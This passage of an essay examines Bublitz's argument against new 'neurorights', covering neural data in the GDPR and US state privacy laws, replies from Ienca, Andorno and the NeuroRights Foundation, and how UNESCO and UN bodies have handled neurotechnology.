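These concerns justify limits on resale and reuse, but not a ban on sales. The gaming company in Bublitz's example could still buy the recordings if it used them only for the game. On its website, the Initiative likewise asks for strict regulation of sales rather than a ban.

### Neural data in data protection law

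Bublitz's own proposal is a very small change to Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which prohibits the processing of sensitive data, such as health and genetic data, unless a listed exception applies. Many brain recordings from medical examinations already count as health data. If Article 9 leaves out other neural data that deserve protection, he would add "neurodata" to its list of sensitive data. He thinks the regulation's real weaknesses come from big data and from businesses that offer services in exchange for personal data.

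Several American states have since taken a similar route. Colorado and California went first, amending existing privacy statutes in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut did the same in 2025, according to LexisNexis' *Legislation regulating neural data picks up steam*. Montana added neural data to its genetic privacy act, much as Bublitz wanted to list it beside genetic data.

Two more states passed laws covering neural data in 2026. Vermont became the fifth state to classify neural data as sensitive (Cooley, *From Maple to Mind Taps*, 2026). The classification is part of a new general privacy law that takes effect on 1 January 2028 (Venable, *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update*, 2026). Delaware's governor signed an amendment to the state's privacy act on 2 September (Future of Privacy Forum, *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act*). From January 2027, it will require companies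 to get opt-in consent before they process neural data.

State laws on neural data vary. Connecticut generally allows companies to process it only if this is reasonably necessary or the consumer expressly consents, according to Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026). Montana has detailed consent rules for collection, marketing, research and disclosure. Its definition covers measurements of the nervous system but excludes information that companies derive from downstream physical signs. Delaware's law goes further by also treating inferences from other data as sensitive when a company uses them to reveal something in a sensitive category, according to Delaware News.

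The argument for including inferences also counts against Bublitz's one-word amendment. According to a World Economic Forum article (2025), legal scholars think the categories of sensitive data are often arbitrary, because companies can draw inferences from almost any data. A list that names neural data but omits similar inferences from typing or eye movements would repeat, on a small scale, the neuroexceptionalism that Bublitz criticises.

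Advocates of neurorights now support a broader version of his approach. In October 2026, Jared Genser, Yuste's co-author and outside general counsel to the NeuroRights Foundation, recommended "starting by protecting neural data and the inferences coming from it as sensitive data", and said the United Nations was converging on this approach. The UN Special Rapporteur on privacy had already argued for a special category in May 2025, as Digital Watch's *Neurotechnology and privacy* (2025) records. Draft guidelines from the Council of Europe apply the principles of its existing data protection treaty, Convention 108, to neural data. Genser has not necessarily given up on new human rights, but his recommendation leaves little disagreement about what data protection law should do first.

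Genser was commenting on a new paper about neural data from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose findings LaCasse describes in *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues* (2026). The paper includes a study of 16 neurotechnology firms in six countries. An OECD analyst concluded that a single approach was unlikely to work because companies collect and use neural data in such different ways. Most of the firms were unsure how the law classifies neural data and how the rules on medical devices, AI and privacy fit together. Genser noticed that the firms had dealt with medical device regulators, but that almost none reported contact with data protection authorities. Adding neural data to a list of sensitive categories will achieve little if the authorities that enforce the list have no contact with the companies.

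Many Americans also live in states without such a law, and the country has no comprehensive federal privacy statute. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue unfair or deceptive uses of neural data, but it has to apply these tests case by case, as Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* (2026). The proposed federal SECURE Data Act would stop states from passing stronger protections, according to EPIC's *Delaware Expands Privacy Law, Charting Path for Other States* (2026). Legislators can adopt ordinary statutes quickly, as Bublitz's approach requires, but other legislators can override them just as easily.

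### Opposite verdicts from the same criteria

Bublitz concludes that none of the five rights passes Alston's test. The table gives his verdict on each right by criterion, with a blank where he gives none. It omits the criterion of relevance across value systems, which he considers only as part of his argument about consensus on enhancement.

| Right | Fundamental value | Adds to existing law | Prospect of consensus | Precise enough |
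|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal identity | Yes, if it protects personality | Little, if it protects personality | | No |
| Free will | | Little, if it means protection from manipulation | | No |
| Mental privacy | Yes | No | | Yes |
| Equal access to augmentation | | | No | No |
| Protection from algorithmic bias | | | | No |

Ienca and Andorno quote four of the same criteria, leaving out relevance across value systems, and conclude that all four of their own rights meet them. They argue that cognitive liberty cannot be reduced to existing rights because every other freedom depends on it, but that shows only that it is important, not that it is new. Freedom of thought is just as basic and is already a human right.

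Mental privacy allows a fairer comparison, because it is on both lists. Ienca and Andorno agree with Bublitz that it is important and precise, but deny that it merely repeats the right to privacy. They argue that traditional privacy rules protect information about a person that is already external, whereas information in the brain is hard to separate from the neural activity that produces it. They call this the "inception problem" and conclude that the law should protect the activity itself, before anyone records it. They add that a device might record brain signals without the person's knowledge.

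This is a better argument for changing data protection law, which deals with recorded data, than for a new human right. General Comment 16 also applies Article 17 to body searches, so the existing right covers access to the person as well as to stored information.

But Alston's criteria do not specify how broadly to interpret an existing right before deciding that a new one repeats it. If the right to privacy covers every private matter, any more specific privacy right will look redundant. A strict reading of the criterion would have ruled out Article 8 of the EU Charter, which protects personal data, because Article 7 already guarantees respect for private life.

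Bublitz concedes that splitting a right off from a broader one can sometimes be useful, for legal clarity or as a symbol, if there are compelling reasons. Showing that a right to mental privacy repeats the existing right to privacy is therefore not enough to reject it, and his case against it depends on whether anyone can supply such reasons. One such reason would be court rulings that let the police scan suspects' brains as readily as they search phones.

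## Developing existing rights instead, and the advocates' answers

Bublitz thinks lawyers can settle hard cases such as the police scan without creating a new human right. The last part of his 2022 paper describes two ways to do this. One starts from a practical problem and works towards legislation, and the other starts from existing human rights and applies them to the problem.

### Two routes and a suspect's brain

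The bottom-up approach has four steps. Lawyers identify the problem and its variations, examine current law, evaluate that law ethically and, if it is inadequate, improve it, usually by amending a statute. They ask only afterwards whether the problem is general enough to need action at a higher level. Bublitz warns that examining current law is tedious, because a problem that no statute mentions may have an answer in a neighbouring field of law. The ethical evaluation should also consider how a rule affects innovation and who bears the risks.

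Bublitz recommends this treatment for several questions, including who may infringe mental privacy and for what purpose. Suppose detectives want to record a murder suspect's brain activity while they show him pictures of knives, to find out whether he recognises the weapon. The suspect may refuse, or he may volunteer in the hope of clearing himself. The detectives may also ask a headset company for recordings it already holds. Different rules could apply in each case, such as those on physical evidence, interrogation or data protection.

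The ethical evaluation would weigh the chance of solving a murder against the intrusion and the risk of error, since an innocent man may recognise the knife because he saw it on the news. A legislature might then amend its code of criminal procedure to forbid compelled recordings and admit voluntary ones only with a judge's approval. If border officials or employers wanted to use the same test, legislators would have reason to look for a more general rule.

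Taking the route from above means working out what each existing right requires in a case its drafters never considered. The absolute protection of freedom of thought would apply to the scan only if recognising a knife counts as a thought. The suspect could also invoke Article 14 of the ICCPR, which forbids the state from compelling an accused person to testify against himself or confess guilt. Bublitz thinks scholars can help by working through such interpretations in advance, because courts often find this hard to do themselves.

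India's Supreme Court dealt with a very similar problem in *Selvi v. State of Karnataka* (2010). Investigators had used lie detectors, "truth serum" and an EEG-based test on suspects. The Court held that using these techniques without consent violated the constitutional right to personal liberty and the protection against self-incrimination. It reached this result without a neuroright, which supports Bublitz, although courts elsewhere may treat a brain recording as physical evidence, like a blood sample, rather than as testimony.

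### Bublitz's later work

Bublitz does not oppose international documents on neurotechnology. His 2022 paper allows for a new instrument one day, though without the Initiative's five rights. *What an International Declaration on Neurotechnologies and Human Rights Could Look like* (2023) offers 25 considerations for such a document, from broad questions to technical details. Bublitz expected UNESCO to adopt a non-binding text that would influence later regulation. He wanted a broader discussion than the "narrow debate about 'neurorights'", which he thought drew attention away from more relevant matters.

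Four commentaries followed in the same journal in 2024. One raised structural and political questions, and another called for an "ecosystem approach" to governance. *Valuing Subjectivity Beyond the Brain, but Also Beyond Psychology and Phenomenology* (2024) agrees with Bublitz that the first declaration would influence later rules, but argues that it should also draw on social theory.

In his 2024 article *Neurotechnologies and human rights*, Bublitz develops existing rights. He argues that every worrying use of neurotechnology interferes either with bodily and mental integrity or with privacy, and that severe interferences may also affect freedom of thought or human dignity. He concludes that existing rights, "reasonably constructed", protect people against "virtually all conceivable threats by neurotechnologies".

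Bublitz's argument depends heavily on the words "reasonably constructed". He calls mental integrity a nascent right and freedom of thought "practically irrelevant" so far, and he has to propose tentative definitions before he can apply them. He admits that courts may not accept his interpretations. He also writes that real case material does not exist yet, although the Indian judgment was more than a decade old and Chile's Supreme Court had ruled on Girardi's headset in 2023. But both courts applied national constitutions, so their rulings are only indirect evidence of how an international court would interpret a treaty.

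Bublitz was more specific about policy in a 2025 Universitat Oberta de Catalunya interview, *We don't need new neurorights, we should develop the ones we have*. He wants a "non-negotiable" ban on interventions that alter or reveal thought without consent, even if this makes police work harder. He also suggests new criminal offences for severe interference and perhaps a moratorium on non-medical brain implants, but warns that excessive restrictions could hold back treatments for brain disorders.

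Bublitz's ban would stop the detectives from scanning an unwilling suspect. In 2017, Ienca and Andorno, two leading advocates of neurorights, saw good initial reasons to allow such a scan with a warrant in serious cases. Bublitz's stricter position fits his worry that new rights might offer weaker protection than existing ones.

The ban is harder to reconcile with his 2022 paper, which listed the loss of criminal evidence among the possible drawbacks of strong mental privacy. A ban based on freedom of thought would have the same drawback. It is also unclear how firm the ban is, because elsewhere in the interview he describes a default prohibition with exceptions in "extraordinary circumstances".

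### Bublitz's earlier case for cognitive liberty

In the 2010s, Bublitz championed cognitive liberty, which appears in no human rights treaty. In a 2013 chapter, which Ienca quotes, he described it as a guarantee of a person's sovereignty over their mind. A 2020 handbook of new human rights included his chapter on mental self-determination and critical reflections by Sabine Michalowski on the need for such a right. In 2022, Bublitz asked the Initiative to show that the rights it proposed were needed.

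Bublitz's positions are compatible if cognitive liberty is another name for what freedom of thought already protects. The title of his 2015 chapter, "Cognitive Liberty or the International Human Right to Freedom of Thought", suggests that it is. He also supported his proposal with the kind of legal scholarship he found missing from the Initiative's proposal.

But Bublitz's definition of cognitive liberty also includes the freedom to alter one's own mind with neurotechnology. This looks like a new right, because freedom of thought protects people from interference by others and does not obviously entitle them to use a brain stimulator. By his own standard, Bublitz would have to show that the new right is necessary and that states could agree on it. He considers such agreement unlikely for a right of access to enhancement.

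### Answers from Ienca and Andorno

Ienca had already made several of the same arguments in *On Neurorights*, which appeared in September 2021, five months before Bublitz's critique. He warned against rights inflation and quoted Alston's criteria. He also cited the philosopher James Nickel, who requires a new human right to respond to a common and serious threat and to be feasible in most countries. Ienca concluded that lawyers should by default treat neurorights as evolutive interpretations of existing rights, and accept one as new only if it passes such tests.

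Bublitz recommends much the same procedure but expects a different result. Ienca thinks neurorights are "not merely repetitive" of existing law, partly because current documents are too vague about what freedom of thought and mental integrity cover. Interpretation can often resolve such vagueness, as Ienca acknowledges when he calls for "either normative interpretation or reform". The two men were also in contact, and in his report for the Council of Europe, Ienca thanks both Bublitz and Yuste among those who commented on drafts or helped shape its ideas.

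It is unclear whether Ienca, Andorno or Yuste ever answered the 2022 paper point by point. The closest to a reply is Andorno's *Analysis of the existing European human rights framework* (2024), which was written for the Council of Europe and cites the paper. Andorno calls the choice between new and reinterpreted rights mainly theoretical. He thinks experts should concentrate on how to protect the rights effectively and balance them against other interests, which is close to what Bublitz had asked for. He also thinks Bublitz's proposed amendment to European data protection law could help.

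Andorno's strongest argument against relying on existing rights is that courts can extend them only so far through interpretation. The European Court of Human Rights calls the European Convention a "living instrument", but it held in *Johnston v. Ireland* (1986) that judges cannot use evolutive interpretation to derive a right that the Convention did not originally include. Andorno does think, however, that the right to private life can already cover neural data.

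Bublitz is less confident about freedom of thought. In 1993 the UN Human Rights Committee interpreted the ICCPR's ban on coercion in matters of belief as covering threats of physical force or penal sanctions. Under that interpretation, the ban might not cover a device that changed someone's beliefs without any threat. Nowak's commentary, on which Bublitz relies, interprets Article 18 more broadly, but it has less authority than the Committee's comment.

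Andorno also doubts that European judgments on mental integrity are comparable to cases about brain devices. In *Jalloh v. Germany* (2006), for example, the authorities forced a suspect to take an emetic to make him vomit up a bag of drugs. Andorno says that the psychological harm in such cases resulted indirectly from how people behaved, whereas a hacked implant would act on the brain directly. This difference seems to help Bublitz, because if judges protect people from indirect mental harm, they have even more reason to protect them from a device that causes it directly.

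Andorno prefers legislation because litigation can take years and usually settles only individual cases. He recommends that the Council of Europe start with a non-binding instrument, and leaves open the possibility of a later protocol to the Oviedo Convention. He would also recognise mental privacy by name, to emphasise that the self is at stake as well as a category of data. Bublitz accepts splitting off a right from an existing one for symbolic purposes when the reasons are compelling, so here they disagree mainly about how strong the reasons are.

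Andorno rejects the part of Bublitz's cognitive liberty that covers enhancement. He argues that it would oblige states to guarantee everyone access to enhancement devices, and he compares the advantage users would gain to doping in sport. The first objection does not follow, because a freedom to use something does not oblige the state to provide it.

### *Minding rights*

Bublitz and Andorno are both among the co-authors of Ligthart, Ienca and colleagues' *Minding rights* (2023). The paper distinguishes three positions:

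- Existing rights protect the mind too little, and new neurorights are necessary to close the gap quickly.
- Existing rights protect the mind too little as lawyers now interpret them, but updated interpretations would be enough.
- Existing rights are sufficient, and nobody needs to add to them or reinterpret them.

The authors say they often hear the third position in policy discussions, but that few scholars defend it in print. They take no position on whether new rights are necessary. Bublitz's own work fits the second position. He thinks lawyers still need to define existing rights more precisely, although his claim that those rights cover virtually every threat may sound like the third.

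Ligthart and colleagues find that the EU Charter, the American Convention on Human Rights and the UN disability convention all explicitly protect mental integrity. Mental privacy has only implicit protection, through the rights to privacy, freedom of thought and freedom of expression, which includes the freedom not to express oneself. Cognitive liberty has no explicit basis in established human rights law.

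The paper also describes a disagreement about freedom of thought. The philosopher Andrea Lavazza considers this right well suited to all the human rights problems that neurotechnology raises. Ienca has argued that it primarily covered socially embedded freedoms such as conscience and religion, not inner cognitive and emotional processes, so he treats cognitive liberty as a distinct right. Nita Farahany, an American legal scholar and another co-author, regards cognitive liberty as a broader right that includes freedom of thought.

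This disagreement matters more in practice than the word "neurorights", because it affects whether the detectives could ever scan an unwilling suspect. A very broad interpretation also has a problem, because teachers and advertisers influence what people think too, and an absolute right can't be balanced against other interests. Ligthart and colleagues conclude that lawyers need a theory of when information about the mind deserves absolute protection, but they do not supply one.

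### The NeuroRights Foundation's review of the treaties

Bublitz had complained that no systematic review of the law supported the Initiative's claim of a gap. The NeuroRights Foundation published one three months later, in May 2022. *International Human Rights Protection Gaps in the Age of Neurotechnology* (Genser, Herrmann and Yuste, 2022) examined seven core UN treaties and sorted their articles into those that already protect against most misuse of neurotechnology, those that could do so with further interpretation, and those that do not.

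They conclude that existing law is "ill-equipped" to protect neurorights, but some of their findings fit Bublitz's argument better. They rate free will, which they also call agency, as the best protected of the five rights, because several treaties already use language broad enough to cover it. They also find that more detailed treaty provisions apply less to neurotechnology than broader ones, which are easier to extend. This finding is a reason to be wary of writing a detailed new right around today's devices.

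They rate identity as the least protected right, partly because the UN's comment on Article 18 does not define "conscience". The missing definition is weak evidence of a gap in the treaty, since a new comment could supply it.

Their example of a forced confession is better. Officials who forced a brain implant on a prisoner to extract a confession would be committing torture. If they used a headset that caused no injury or suffering, Genser and colleagues argue, their conduct might not meet the definition in the convention against torture. The ICCPR would still forbid them to compel a confession from an accused person. But the torture convention's duties to criminalise torture and to prosecute or extradite suspected torturers might not apply. The example therefore shows a gap in protection, though not a complete lack of it.

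Genser and colleagues want UN committees to close such gaps by writing or amending general comments. They also suggest new non-binding standards, such as a General Assembly declaration. Under their proposal, states would consider a binding treaty on neurorights only if these measures left sufficient gaps. The NeuroRights Foundation's *Advocacy* likewise describes part of its work at the UN as a push to "clarify and further interpret international law".

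The two sides disagree much less than Bublitz's call to stop lobbying suggests. Both want lawyers to interpret existing treaties first, and neither rules out a new instrument later. They still disagree about whether unclear law amounts to a gap and whether the five rights belong in a declaration. Equal access to enhancement also remains in dispute, because no plausible interpretation of privacy or freedom of thought would create a right to it.

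Genser and colleagues see growing consensus around their framework, but some of their evidence is poor. They cite Chile's constitutional amendment, which names none of the five rights. They also cite the Tshwane Principles on national security and access to information, which date from 2013, four years before the *Nature* comment.

### The course taken by UNESCO and the UN

UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee came close to the advocates' position in 2021. Bublitz recounts that it recommended both further interpretation of existing rights and "the proclamation of new human rights", for example in a universal declaration. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. UNESCO uses recommendations to ask governments to adjust their laws and policies, but recommendations cannot by themselves create binding human rights.

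UN human rights bodies have focused on existing rights. The UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee's *Impact, opportunities and challenges of neurotechnology* (2024) lists the rights particularly at risk, including freedom of thought, privacy, personal integrity and fair trial. This approach resembles Bublitz's route from above, but it does not commit the Committee to rejecting new rights.

In a 2025 resolution, the UN Human Rights Council welcomed the report and stressed "the importance of applying the existing human rights framework", while noting that neurotechnologies may lack adequate regulation. It also called for new guidelines, according to *Neurotechnology and the Governance of the Mind* by GESDA, a Geneva foundation for science and diplomacy. Ana Brian Nougrères, the UN Special Rapporteur on privacy, wants a model law on neurotechnologies and neural data, according to JURIST's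 *Lack of international model law for neurotechnology and neurodata raises privacy concerns* (2025). Her proposal would create new rules to protect an existing right, much as Bublitz recommends.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended in a report dated 27 August 2026 that states prohibit compulsory or coercive use of neurotechnology in the justice system, according to Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026). The ban would cover brain-based lie detection and devices said to read thoughts, intentions or memories. Any other use in the justice system would require informed, explicit and revocable consent.

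Guterres also warns that the authorities might obtain recordings from consumer devices and use them as evidence. According to Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026), Claudia Fuentes Julio, a senior UN human rights official, warned when she presented the report in October that neurotechnology could endanger fair trials, privacy and freedom of thought. All three are existing rights. The proposed ban is close to the one Bublitz called for in 2025, but it does not bind governments.

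None of this shows that Bublitz's paper influenced the UN. In September 2021, before the paper appeared, Guterres had called for "clarifying our application of human rights frameworks" to neurotechnology and other new fields. The NeuroRights Foundation says he made neurotechnology a human rights priority because of a meeting with its representatives. If so, advocates of neurorights helped put the subject on the UN's agenda, even though UN bodies have so far worked mainly with existing rights.
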